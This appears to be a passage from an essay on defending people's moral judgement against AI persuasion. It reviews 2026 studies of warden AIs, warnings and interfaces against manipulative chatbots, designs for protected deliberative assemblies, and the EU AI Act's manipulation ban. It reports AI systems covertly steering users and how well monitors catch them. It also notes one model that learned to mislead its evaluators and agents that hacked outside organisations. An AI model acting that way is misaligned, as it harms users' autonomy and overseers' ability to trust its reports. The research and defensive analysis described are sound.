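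Using the earlier numbers, if the sender offers the best of five arguments for a view and Alice's AI replies with the best of five against it, both will find something to send 91% of the time, whether the view is right or wrong. After reading the two arguments, Alice should be back at even odds. The reply cancels the sender's influence but doesn't help her learn whether the view is right.

She would learn more if her AI looked at twenty arguments, chosen without favouring either side, and told her that twelve supported the view and eight opposed it. Under the same assumptions, that would justify about 84% confidence in the view. But nobody knows what a fair sample of moral arguments looks like. If the AI drew its sample from published philosophy, it would find few arguments for a view that hardly anyone had yet defended.

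A good counterargument can also expose a false claim, as probably happened in the COVID-19 debates, but it helps less against a premise that Alice simply finds obvious. Her AI can make the opposite premise seem attractive too, but then she has to choose between two intuitions, both influenced by AI.

Shah also suggested what an AI should do when the way it presents a question would decide the answer. If it can predict that Alice will reach different views depending on the order of its questions, it should ask her how she wants it to help her reflect. If that doesn't settle the matter, it can choose between the options at random or take an average.

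Alice could, for example, ask her AI to put the two sides in random order, give them equal space, and make her wait a week before acting on anything that changes her mind. These rules would limit what both her AI and outsiders could gain from clever presentation. But she should choose them before she sees the slaughterhouse film, because afterwards the film may also influence which safeguards she thinks she needs.

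## What have tests of protection against AI persuasion found?

In 2026, several research groups tested defences on volunteers while an AI tried to influence them. Most of the defences helped, some a great deal, but we can learn much more from these tests about how to stop people from being swayed than about how to help them judge well.

### A second AI that watches the first

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a defender AI. Its 120 participants each made four decisions after talking to an AI: whom to hire, which files to let a coding assistant open, which plan to present to a company's board, and which fund to buy. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to get them to make the worse choice. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation live and could send them private notes but couldn't block anything.

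The manipulating AI succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points for the fund, 39 for the files and 38 for the plan. It fell by only 19 points for the hiring decision, and that drop could have been due to chance.

The warden also did some harm. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the right choice 8.6 points less often. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the fund task, it sometimes treated an honest adviser's interest in the highest expected return as possible manipulation, which reinforced the worries of people already concerned about the worst case. How much risk to accept depends partly on what a person wants, so the warden's warnings favored some values over others while appearing only to protect against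 manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that wardens might treat some value systems as more suspect than others.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often people meet manipulation. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warden with these results does more good than harm only when more than about a fifth of the conversations it monitors are manipulative. Being scammed is usually worse than missing an opportunity, so a warden against scams could be worthwhile even when manipulation is less common than that. But if nearly everyone who writes to Alice about animals is sincere, a warden like this could make her thinking worse.

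The researchers also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations, with an AI playing the person making the decision. Manipulating AIs succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden. A warden no more capable than the AI it was protecting cut this to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator cut it to 10.8%. So wardens provided most of the benefit without matching the manipulator's capability, although Christiano's argument for defender AIs assumes that they match it. Explanations made a bigger difference than matching the manipulator's capability did. The manipulators' success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only signal a risk. However, the AI stand-ins followed the warden's advice more closely than people did, so these figures are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how people would behave.

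A weak warden probably did so well because the manipulation was easy to spot. In one conversation, the AI kept pushing a fund after the user had worked out that another was better. In another, it used guilt and peer pressure. The manipulator's standard instructions also didn't mention a warden, so it had no particular reason to avoid tactics a warden would catch. Dai's patient correspondent, who sends only messages that look like normal philosophy, would be a much harder test.

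### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

A warning might work by helping people notice manipulation, or it might change what they do even if they don't notice any. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues measured these effects separately in *AI Watchdog* (2026). They asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten points, the researchers had the chatbot try to manipulate the user, for example by flattering them, favouring one brand, or claiming human memories.

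A separate AI checked each reply. In two of the five groups, when this AI detected a trick, an animated dog barked and users saw a prompt to reconsider. One of these groups could dismiss the prompt, while the other had to answer it in writing before continuing. Two more groups learned about the tricks beforehand, and one of those also practised writing a manipulative message.

| Protection | Followed the chatbot's steer | Planted tricks that users flagged |
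|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and practice | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning they had to answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. It didn't make them flag more tricks or report more awareness of manipulation afterwards, and 80% of all participants flagged none of the planted tricks. With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed smaller effects. It also doesn't show that the dismissable warning worked better than the other three kinds of protection.

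This is encouraging if people can't stay vigilant all day. But it also suggests that some of them may have swapped one influence for another. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge this, calling such a monitor "a second layer of persuasion". They want independent auditors to check it. They also want it to run on the user's own device, because a company that read everyone's conversations could learn who was easiest to steer.

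The warnings also appeared too often. People who could dismiss them received about 13 in 28 replies, including about four at points where the researchers had planted no manipulation. The dismissable warning clearly improved hotel choices. Half of the unprotected group picked a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those with the warning. But following the chatbot wasn't always a mistake. After flattering the user, the chatbot made a suggestion that might have been good, yet people who rejected it counted as having resisted manipulation.

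### Showing people the hidden motive

The largest reduction came from an interface that told people what the AI was doing and why. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics, including overwork, company data and intercultural values. The chatbot was secretly pushing a harmful aim. About half of the participants saw a notice after its third reply warning that it could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking a label highlighted the relevant words, explained how they might influence the reader and named the possible motive behind them.

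On a 100-point scale, people without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with the interface moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those with the interface rated the chatbot as less ethical and less reliable, but many kept talking to it much as before. About 40% of their messages offered no resistance, and they questioned the chatbot's motives about a sixth as often as they questioned what it said.

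The interface displayed the tactic and motive that the chatbot had chosen before each reply, whereas Alice's AI would have to detect them. When two of the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more often than chance. The 78% is therefore closer to what a defender could achieve if it already knew the attacker's plan. The AI in the watchdog study detected its targets much more reliably, but it was looking for five kinds of behaviour that the researchers had planted and described to it.

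Every chatbot in this experiment also had a harmful aim, so a participant who ignored everything the chatbot said would have got a perfect result. We therefore can't tell whether the interface would have made people reject an honest adviser.

People in both groups also ended up about 11 points more confident in their answers after talking to an AI that was trying to mislead them. The interface largely stopped the chatbot from changing people's beliefs, but it didn't stop them from becoming more confident. If the same happened to Alice, each attack she resisted might leave her more attached to her initial view, whether or not it was right.

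### A short warning before the conversation

All these defences monitor the conversation as it happens. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a much simpler defence, giving people a short message before they talked to a chatbot. It told them that AI models can sound convincing, that someone can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue.

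Two experiments included 3,208 Americans. In the first, a chatbot argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, it argued about one of fifteen political questions, such as whether the country would have fewer problems if it put more emphasis on traditional family ties. It argued against the participant's starting view, or for a randomly chosen side if the participant was near the middle of the scale.

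Across both experiments, the warning reduced belief change by 48.1%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Without it, people moved an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that movement was probably ordinary drift towards the middle, which no warning could prevent, so the reduction in persuasion itself may have been larger. In the second experiment, also warning people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI didn't fall significantly.

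Warnings don't always help this much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. Even when the researchers told them about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, only slightly fewer than without the warning. They may not have minded, since a sponsored book can still be good.

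### Better judgement or just more resistance?

A useful warning should weaken bad arguments more than good ones. If it halves the effect of every argument, Alice may need twenty good arguments to change her mind when ten would have been enough. The warning would protect her from Bob, but it would also make it harder for anyone to correct her mistakes.

Orchinik and Rand's experiments can't show whether the protection they tested made people reject sound arguments as well as unsound ones. Every chatbot was trying to persuade, and most of the issues had reasonable arguments on both sides, so there was no way to tell which changes of mind were errors. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge this and leave the question to future research. Participants' trust in AI remained stable, which is mildly reassuring, but a person can trust AI in general and still dismiss a sound argument from a particular chatbot.

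Orchinik and Rand found no significant variation in the warning's effect across topics and styles of argument. This is weak evidence that the warning didn't make people more discerning, because if it had, it might have weakened emotional appeals more than factual ones. However, they hadn't designed the experiments to settle this question.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* gives stronger grounds for concern, because the chatbot it tested had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence. Telling people that the chatbot was meant to persuade them still cut its effect roughly in half, with an estimated reduction on all 60 issues. A label saying only that it was an AI made no real difference, since nearly everyone already knew.

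People were therefore discounting factual arguments too. Some discount is sensible for hand-picked facts, but nobody knows whether half is the right amount. Half also can't be right for every issue if some of the chatbot's conclusions were true and others weren't.

Training may do a little better than a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave people a tutorial in which they played a language model going through the stages of its training. Among 274 Americans, the tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42% compared with a video on the history of AI. The share of people persuaded fell in all three situations tested, including an appeal for the charity Save the Children and a request for money with no stated purpose. But among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity on average ($71.81 versus $62.54) and less to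 the unexplained request ($43.18 versus $60.82). That looks like discernment, but few people paid in some groups and the difference could easily be chance.

The warden experiment measured most directly how protection affects both manipulative and honest AI, and its results are fairly good. The warden reduced the success of manipulative AI about four times as much as that of honest AI. It could do this partly because each task gave it something to check the advice against, such as a candidate's profile or the odds of a fund paying out.

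### Studying manipulation in order to resist it

Researchers could develop better defences if they knew more about how AI might manipulate people. In 2023 the AI researcher Tom Davidson proposed having AI systems look for manipulation techniques under controlled conditions and describe them in terms people can understand. Researchers would then teach people to recognise the techniques and train other AIs to detect them. Repeating this with each new generation of AI should keep defenders slightly ahead, because they would see new techniques before anyone used them outside the tests. People could also check a random sample of the detectors' results.

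One objection is that the findings would also help attackers. One reader compared the proposal to research that makes viruses more dangerous to study them, and listed criminals, autocrats and advertisers among those who would want the results. Resisting a technique may also be harder to learn than using it, and even if it isn't, people who haven't had the training would still be exposed. The reader suggested that researchers might do best to record how easily they found the techniques and then destroy the results.

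I think the objection is stronger against teaching the public than against training detectors. A lesson meant for millions of people can't stay secret, but a company could keep a detector's training material secret, at least for a while. The watchdog study also gives little reason to rely on lessons alone, since neither briefing clearly reduced how often people followed the chatbot.

Another difficulty with applying Davidson's method to moral questions is that researchers need many examples in which they already know what is true. They would need these to find techniques that work as well for false conclusions as for true ones, and signs that appear more often when an AI is defending something false. They could study arguments about history or computer code and apply the lessons to ethics, but some would probably carry over badly. For example, a vivid description of suffering may be a distraction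 in an argument about code but the most relevant evidence in an argument about slaughterhouses.

### What a moral test would have to change

Suppose Alice had used one of these defences when the animal-rights group sent her its film. A detector that looks for guilt and emotional pressure would very likely have flagged the film, but it would also have flagged much of what abolitionists published about the slave trade. The warden's instructions were to step in when the person it was protecting showed signs of being "swayed inappropriately". A fund's odds and fees show what is inappropriate, but Alice is still trying to work that out for the film.

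Tests of debate have also had the advantage of using questions with right answers. Carro and colleagues got their best result by combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Researchers could still learn something about moral arguments by planting known flaws in them. They could write two versions of an argument about fish, one valid and one that changes the meaning of "pain" halfway through, and see whether a defender AI weakens the flawed version more. They could also give the defender honest arguments for unpopular conclusions and count how often it flags them. This would test how well the defender handles logic and evidence, but not how it treats a premise that some people find obvious and others find absurd.

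The other large gap in the evidence is how well protection works over time. The warden and the interface protected people during a single conversation of about ten exchanges. Teng and colleagues found that moral judgements still differed two weeks after a chat, but none of the 2026 tests of protection checked whether the benefits lasted that long. People also get used to warnings. If Alice read 28 AI replies a day and her AI raised false alarms as often as the watchdog did, she would see nearly 1,500 false alarms in a year and would probably stop reading the warnings long before the year ended.

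Help from an AI also doesn't necessarily teach people to manage without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI corrected false beliefs but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones. Alice might therefore need her defender for as long as she kept thinking about animals, and whoever controlled its warnings could spend years influencing what she took seriously.

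## What would a protected setting for moral reflection need?

Alice might depend less on her defender AI if she did her thinking somewhere fewer persuaders could reach. Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill have proposed the long reflection, a period of history set aside for moral thinking, but have left most of its design open.

### What the long reflection settles and leaves open

Ord's long reflection begins once humanity has made itself safe from extinction and similar disasters. Its aim is a final answer to which future would be best. If people can't agree even after ideal reflection, Ord would look for the best compromise between the remaining views. He guesses that this process would be worth "centuries (or more)" before anyone makes major irreversible changes. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the idea, quotes the main passages from *The Precipice*.

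*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects two 2018 interviews in which MacAskill went into more detail. He imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, with as little as possible locked in. He thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He would have them supply arguments, and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people made the judgements. He also said someone still needed to work out how to structure the process.

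Leaving the judgement to people stops an AI from deciding for them, but it does little to stop an AI from changing their minds. The animal-rights group's film could count as a new moral experience. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill hoped for values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory" (quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). A reviewer in Prospect liked this idea of letting opinions compete so that the best ones win over time. But the most persuasive opinions could win instead. MacAskill's more recent writing mostly restates the goal of structuring debate so that better arguments win.

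The setting may also have to last for years. Stefan Torges of Forethought, in *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), reports that some thinkers now expect AI to compress moral reflection into weeks or months. He thinks they have confused two kinds of reflection. In his view, AI can greatly speed up learning facts, but people change their values through experience and practice, which take about as long as they always have.

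### Putting the debate off

Christiano wants people to postpone most moral debate until the most dangerous phase of AI development is over. By then, defences should be better, and nobody would have to judge moral arguments while keeping up with rapid change. He thinks humanity has time to wait. He estimated that each year of delay in settling space would lose roughly a billionth of the future's value, so even a thousand years would lose only a millionth.

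The harm of pausing moral debate looks different to anyone who cares about animals alive today. Forethought's *Better Futures* says that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. If the pause left farming as it is for ten years, people would slaughter about 730 billion.

Christiano himself was unsure whether people would stop arguing, or would carry on online and tell their AIs not to protect them from any manipulation that came with it. This worried him more than whether communities could recover their trust in one another afterwards.

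He has good reason to worry. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* criticizes MacAskill for paying too little attention to conscience, and conscience would break a truce like this one. A woman who believes that hens are being tortured will not keep quiet for a decade just because an alignment researcher thinks the timing is bad. Others would break it for less noble reasons. Christiano expected people who do well in shouting matches, or who can afford a lot of advertising, to use those advantages while they still could.

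People who ignored the truce would also campaign unopposed. Suppose one person in ten keeps campaigning, and the campaigners recruit enough people to grow by 5% a year. After thirty years they make up 43% of the population. The people who kept the truce would then start their debate in a society that the campaigners had been persuading for thirty years.

Some moral questions can't wait until the dangerous phase is over. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI could invite every other country to a one-month convention to write a constitution for a world with advanced AI. The delegates would have to consider how to divide up the resources of space and what rights AI systems should have. Both are moral questions that would need at least provisional answers during that phase.

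### Choosing the sources and the people

While she waits, Alice could draw her moral evidence only from carefully chosen sources. This would keep out the film, the friendly correspondent's books, and anything else a stranger had picked for its effect on her. But whoever chooses the sources could then steer her more easily than any stranger could, because she would have no other moral evidence.

Bias in choosing speakers can be hard to prove. Suppose sixty people offer to testify about farming, thirty on each side, and an organiser has room for twenty. He picks thirteen from the side he favours and seven from the other. A random draw would be at least that lopsided, in one direction or the other, about 17% of the time, so he can plausibly blame luck. Drawing the names at random in public would remove this excuse, though he would still decide whose names to include.

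The choice of members matters just as much. Suppose a country is evenly divided and the organisers send out random invitations. If 6% of one camp accept and 4% of the other, the assembly will be split 60 to 40 from the start. *Reading List Preview* raises a subtler version. The people who turn up for a long reflection will be people who like reflecting, and they may come to think that anyone who disagrees hasn't reflected enough.

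Christiano suggested communities built for moral reflection, with members whose history everyone can trust. This would make it harder to plant an agent, or someone whom an AI has spent years preparing. But members would give up a lot of privacy, and people who know that others will inspect their records may avoid reading anything odd. A strict rule would also exclude many people. For example, a community that barred anyone who uses AI for companionship would turn away about half of American teenagers.

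### Splitting up and meeting again

Several separate groups are safer than one because a misleading argument that persuades one group doesn't automatically reach the others. Their agreement is also stronger evidence. Suppose each of five groups has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, whatever the others decide, and both answers seem equally likely beforehand. If all five agree, they are right about 98.6% of the time. If they all repeat the view of the same AI adviser instead, they are right only 70% of the time, the same as a single group. Nobody can measure these chances for a moral question, but the advantage of independence doesn't depend on the exact figures.

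The groups will drift apart even if nobody manipulates them. *Better Futures* compares moral reflection to a random walk, in which people start from the same spot and wander at random. In the simplest model, the average distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so after a hundred years they are on average ten times as far apart as after one year. Using AI advisers with different training and personalities could widen the gap. So if Bob's group comes back with strange opinions, Alice's group can't conclude that someone has captured it.

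But Alice's group can't rule out manipulation either. Suppose a successful manipulation would harm the group 20 times as much as an honest exchange would benefit it. The group should then refuse to listen if it puts the chance of manipulation above about 5%. Bob's group can reason the same way, so two sincere groups might never speak again. If Alice's group could undo most of the damage later, so that manipulation did only twice as much harm as an honest exchange did good, it could listen at any risk up to 33%. The groups will therefore find it much easier to meet again if neither has to make irreversible decisions based on what it hears.

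Christiano also suggested that returning groups could share details of their history. AI inspectors might make this less intrusive. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) proposes using them to check countries' compliance with a treaty without leaking their secrets. A similar inspector could read a group's private records and report only whether an outsider had been steering its discussions. Both groups would have to trust the inspector, which would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to deceive them.

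Power can also shift during the separation. Christiano pointed out that Alice and Bob may talk slowly while their AIs compete at full speed, so that either Alice or Bob becomes vastly more influential before they reach an agreement. The winner would then have much less reason to compromise. He suggested, among other things, that they agree early to avoid finding out who is ahead until they have settled on fair terms. A protected setting might therefore have to keep out some news as well as some arguments.

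### Changing slowly and changing back

Christiano wants people to change their own minds and natures slowly, even when technology would let them change much faster. Slower change gives friends more chances to notice that something has gone wrong, but people who take their time may fall behind those who don't. He had pictured ten years or more of ordinary human reflection, perhaps a generation, but admitted that this might not be realistic.

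AI could undermine a slow process just by predicting how it will end. Torges imagines a man who would grow cynical if an AI predicted he would, and generous if it predicted that instead. Either prediction would come true, so the AI would choose his character by choosing which one to give him. An adviser in a protected setting should probably not tell people what they will conclude.

Reversible conclusions protect against mistakes that other safeguards miss. They matter most when a persuader can keep trying. Suppose a bad proposal has a 5% chance of winning each year's vote, and a win is permanent. Then it has a 64% chance of winning at least once in twenty years. If every win must be confirmed by a second, independent vote, that chance falls to about 5%. The rule also slows good proposals. A proposal with a 60% chance of winning each vote would almost certainly pass within five years if it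 needed only one win, but requiring confirmation lowers that chance to 89%.

The second vote helps only if voters have had a chance to get away from whatever influenced the first. It will add little if the same people vote again while the same AI companions are still talking to them.

Temporary arrangements can also gradually become permanent. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He hopes that a period of reflection could be extended in the same way, with a one-month pause in AI development giving people time to see that they need a longer one. The two processes would look alike at first. A partial safeguard is to let every decision lapse unless people outside the group that made it vote to renew it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that AI tools for making binding commitments could lock in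 choices before people are wise enough to make them, and Christiano favoured restricting some such commitments.

### The case against isolation

Each of these protections keeps something useful out. Alice and her AI can't work out everything that a farmer or a slaughterhouse worker knows. *Better Futures* attributes much of the progress against discrimination and cruelty to the arguments, protests and strikes of the people who suffered from them. A protected assembly of slaveholders in 1800 could have deliberated calmly for years without hearing from anyone who had been enslaved. Animals can't campaign for themselves, so they depend on people whom the organisers may regard as troublemakers.

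Isolation also removes the penalty for reasoning badly, because a community whose AI protects its wealth no longer falls behind as a result. Christiano worried that everyone else might just have to wait for its reasoning to improve.

Dai suspected that the problem goes deeper, and asked whether people had learned to deliberate as well as they do only because of competition. In his account, present standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Beliefs also work partly as signals, like clothes, so standards of reasoning can drift as fashions do. Competition used to favour groups that happened upon good standards, and Dai saw nothing that would stop the drift without it.

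Christiano replied that this was a difference of degree, since anywhere from a few people to nearly everyone might go wrong without competition. He saw little evidence of lasting decline, and he noted that violence and insecure property, both of which his plan would remove, are essential to many accounts of it. Dai answered that nobody could have direct evidence about the far future, but that he could already see severe decline around him. Several people close to him had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen, and he couldn't talk them out of it. He asked why Christiano expected people like them to eventually recover.

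Christiano guessed that competition might prevent about half of the failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, but few of the harder ones. That estimate may be too optimistic for moral views, because a company that misjudges its market loses money, but one that misjudges how much hens suffer may make more. *Better Futures* gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. The pressure would have worked just as well if the original doctrine had been right.

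So competition mainly tests beliefs about facts. That test is still worth keeping, since people who reason carelessly about prices probably reason carelessly about ethics too. Christiano suggested preserving some safe forms of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. He also thought careful groups should identify which of their choices would make them lose in the outside world, and ask whether they still stood by them.

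### What juries and assemblies already do

Courts have long tried to protect ordinary people from persuasion while they decide something important. A judge keeps out some kinds of evidence, both sides question the witnesses, and jurors may not do their own research. Courts rarely sequester a jury, which means housing it away from the public and the press, and the O. J. Simpson murder trial of 1995 shows why. The jurors spent about nine months in a hotel, and the judge dismissed ten of them during the trial. Cut off from everyone else, the jurors grew so attached to the deputies who guarded them that most of the jury once refused to come to court after officials removed three of those deputies.

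Citizens' assemblies rely on balance instead. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 citizens and a judge as chair, spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and members went home between meetings. It heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners on both sides and women who had faced the decision. The members recommended a much more liberal law, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The vote is evidence that the public could accept the recommendation, but not that the recommendation was right.

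After the Irish assembly voted on abortion, its organisers learned that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. Nobody seems to have been trying to influence the outcome, but someone who wanted to could have exploited the same weakness in recruitment.

Trials of AI in deliberation suggest some uses for it. Deliberative polls had brought the two parties closer together, but the AI chats that Hewitt and colleagues tested did not, which is a reason to use AI for information and keep human opponents in the discussion. Carro and colleagues got better results by combining people's separate verdicts than by having them talk in groups, so an assembly should collect private judgements before its members influence one another. These trials dealt with policies and facts, and none included a hostile outsider trying to infiltrate the process.

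### One assembly of 100 people

Suppose a country asks 100 people how its laws should weigh an animal's suffering against equal suffering in a human. The organisers choose the members by public lottery, balance the group by age, region and starting view, and pay members for their time. The members form five groups of twenty. They live at home and meet for one weekend a month over six months, which takes 1,200 days of members' time in total.

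Sixty witnesses testify. Meat and egg producers nominate twenty, animal-protection groups nominate twenty, and the organisers draw the other twenty by lot from people with direct experience, such as farmers, vets and slaughterhouse workers. Each group of twenty members hears a different twelve witnesses, four of each kind, so a misleading witness at first reaches only one group. Each group of members also calls two witnesses of its own, so that neither the organisers nor the campaigners control everything it hears.

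Members of the public can write in, and each group reads a random selection of the letters. The organisers accept only one letter from each verified person. Without that limit, a campaign that used AI to write 9,000 of 10,000 letters would supply, on average, nine-tenths of the selection.

Each group has two AI advisers from different developers, and the five groups use different pairs. The advisers answer questions on the record. They may not start conversations, remember individual members between meetings or predict what anyone will conclude. At home, members' own AIs hold back messages about the question from strangers.

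The groups work separately for four months, and then every member casts a sealed vote. In the fifth month the groups exchange transcripts and written reasons. In the sixth, members form new groups, each with four people from every original group, and vote again in private. The organisers publish both results, so everyone can see how far opinion moved once the groups met.

A proposal passes if it wins at least 67 of the 100 final votes and a majority within at least four of the five original groups. If a persuader has captured one whole group and the other 80 members are evenly divided, he gets 60 votes and loses. If he has captured two groups, he can win with just 27 of the other 60 votes, as long as 11 come from each of two groups and 5 from the last. The rule therefore protects well against the capture of one group but poorly against the capture of two.

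| Rule | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public lottery, balanced by starting view | Organisers who pick sympathetic members | Some of the best-informed people are left out |
| Different witnesses for each group | One misleading witness reaching everyone | Groups may miss important testimony for four months |
| Different AI advisers for each group | A blind spot or hidden aim in one system | Groups may drift further apart |
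| Sealed vote before the groups mix | Pressure to conform | Members may feel bound by their first answer |
| 67 votes and four of the five groups | Capture of a single group | A sound proposal with 60 supporters fails |
| Confirmation a year later by 100 new people | A persuader who gets lucky once | At least a year's delay |
| Expiry after ten years | Permanent mistakes | Campaigners can try again each time |

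The organisers could rehearse with a historical dispute whose answer they know, with one witness secretly paid to mislead. If the witness misled most of a group, the organisers could change the procedure before the group considered the real question. Like other tests with known answers, the rehearsal would show little about how members judge moral premises.

Members chosen by lottery also bring with them any influence that has already affected the wider population. If ten years of AI campaigns had changed how most of the country felt about animals, most of the 100 members would arrive with those feelings, and so would most of the 100 people who checked their work a year later. The organisers could fill one of the five groups with people from countries the campaigns had never reached, if any such countries remained, but they would then have to explain to voters why foreigners were helping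 to decide the law on hens.

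## Could agreements or laws restrict AI persuasion aimed at people's values?

An assembly's rules bind only its participants, so they can't stop AI systems from influencing everyone else for ten years before it meets. That would take a law, or an agreement among the people whose AIs do the persuading. The European Union already has a law against manipulative AI, but it probably wouldn't stop an AI from gradually persuading a willing adult to adopt a new morality.

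### What the EU ban covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI, starting with harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide this ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
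3. The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour substantially, or have that effect. They do so by impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she otherwise wouldn't have made.
4. The result causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

Parts of this are broad. It applies to free, open-source systems, and it covers manipulation that nobody intended. The guidelines give the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn approval from human raters, much as the model that Wen and colleagues trained learned to mislead its evaluators. Drawing on consumer law, the guidelines also note that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, so Bob's ten true findings aren't automatically allowed.

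Other parts of the ban are narrow. Because it carries the Act's highest fines (up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher), the Commission wants regulators to interpret it narrowly. The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but has to be open about its aims and give accurate information. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

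### Six months with a missionary chatbot

Suppose a small movement believes that only the number of minds that exist matters, and it offers a chatbot to anyone curious. Alice talks to it most evenings for six months and enjoys it. By the end she shares the movement's belief, gives it a tenth of her income, and has told her own AI to use everything it has gathered to create as many minds as possible.

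The first condition clearly holds. The second depends on how much the chatbot disclosed. If it told Alice at the start that it aimed to convert her, and explained how it chose its arguments, she knew about the influence and accepted it. The guidelines treat awareness and consent as signs of persuasion. They would even allow subliminal techniques in a language-learning app whose users had freely agreed to them. If the chatbot hid its aim and exploited her loneliness, a regulator would have a much better case.

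The third condition is harder to prove. A new belief isn't a decision, although the guidelines say that the impairment can affect how people form beliefs. Alice's donations and her instructions to her AI are decisions. But the regulator would have to show that the chatbot's techniques plausibly led her to make decisions she wouldn't have made otherwise, and she might have made the same ones after six months of honest reflection.

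The ban most likely wouldn't cover Alice's case, because the fourth condition requires harm. The main harms it covers are physical, psychological, financial and economic, and Alice is healthy and can afford the donations. If the creed is wrong, she will devote her share of the future to the wrong goal, which is a far more important loss. But a court couldn't count that as harm without deciding which morality is right.

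The Act also covers only harm to people. If the poultry company's chatbot persuaded Alice that hens feel nothing, most of the harm would fall on hens and so would not be covered.

Whether the ban applies depends heavily on the outcome. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapy chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, and it falls outside the ban because any discomfort is temporary and the users end up healthier. That is reasonable for smoking, because doctors agree on what is good for people, but a movement that sincerely believes in its creed would say that its chatbot improves people's morals in the same way.

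Akbulut and colleagues contrast Article 5's focus on outcomes with their own approach, which also treats the manipulative process as a harm. They add that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban's goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions, but Article 5 doesn't ban undermining that ability unless there is also significant harm. Removing the harm condition would help against a chatbot that hid what it was doing, but not against one that persuaded people openly.

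### Who would bring a case

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it would apply only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's 2026 review of the Act's list of banned practices. At the time of the review, countries were still choosing the authorities responsible. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries for 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On 2 August, the Commission gained its own powers to investigate and enforce (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

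Amendments that came into force in July 2026 also changed who enforces the Act. The text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, including the big companies' own chatbots. A small movement that built its chatbot on someone else's model would usually answer to a national authority instead.

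The same amendments left the manipulation ban unchanged and added two others, against AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. These were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) accepts that the new bans limit freedom of expression, and justifies this partly on the grounds that they are closely tailored. For example, the first covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. A ban on moral manipulation would be much harder to tailor. An inspector can usually recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but may find nothing wrong with any single message in Alice's six months of conversation.

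Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the first big test of enforcement, an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. The investigation does not concern persuasion.

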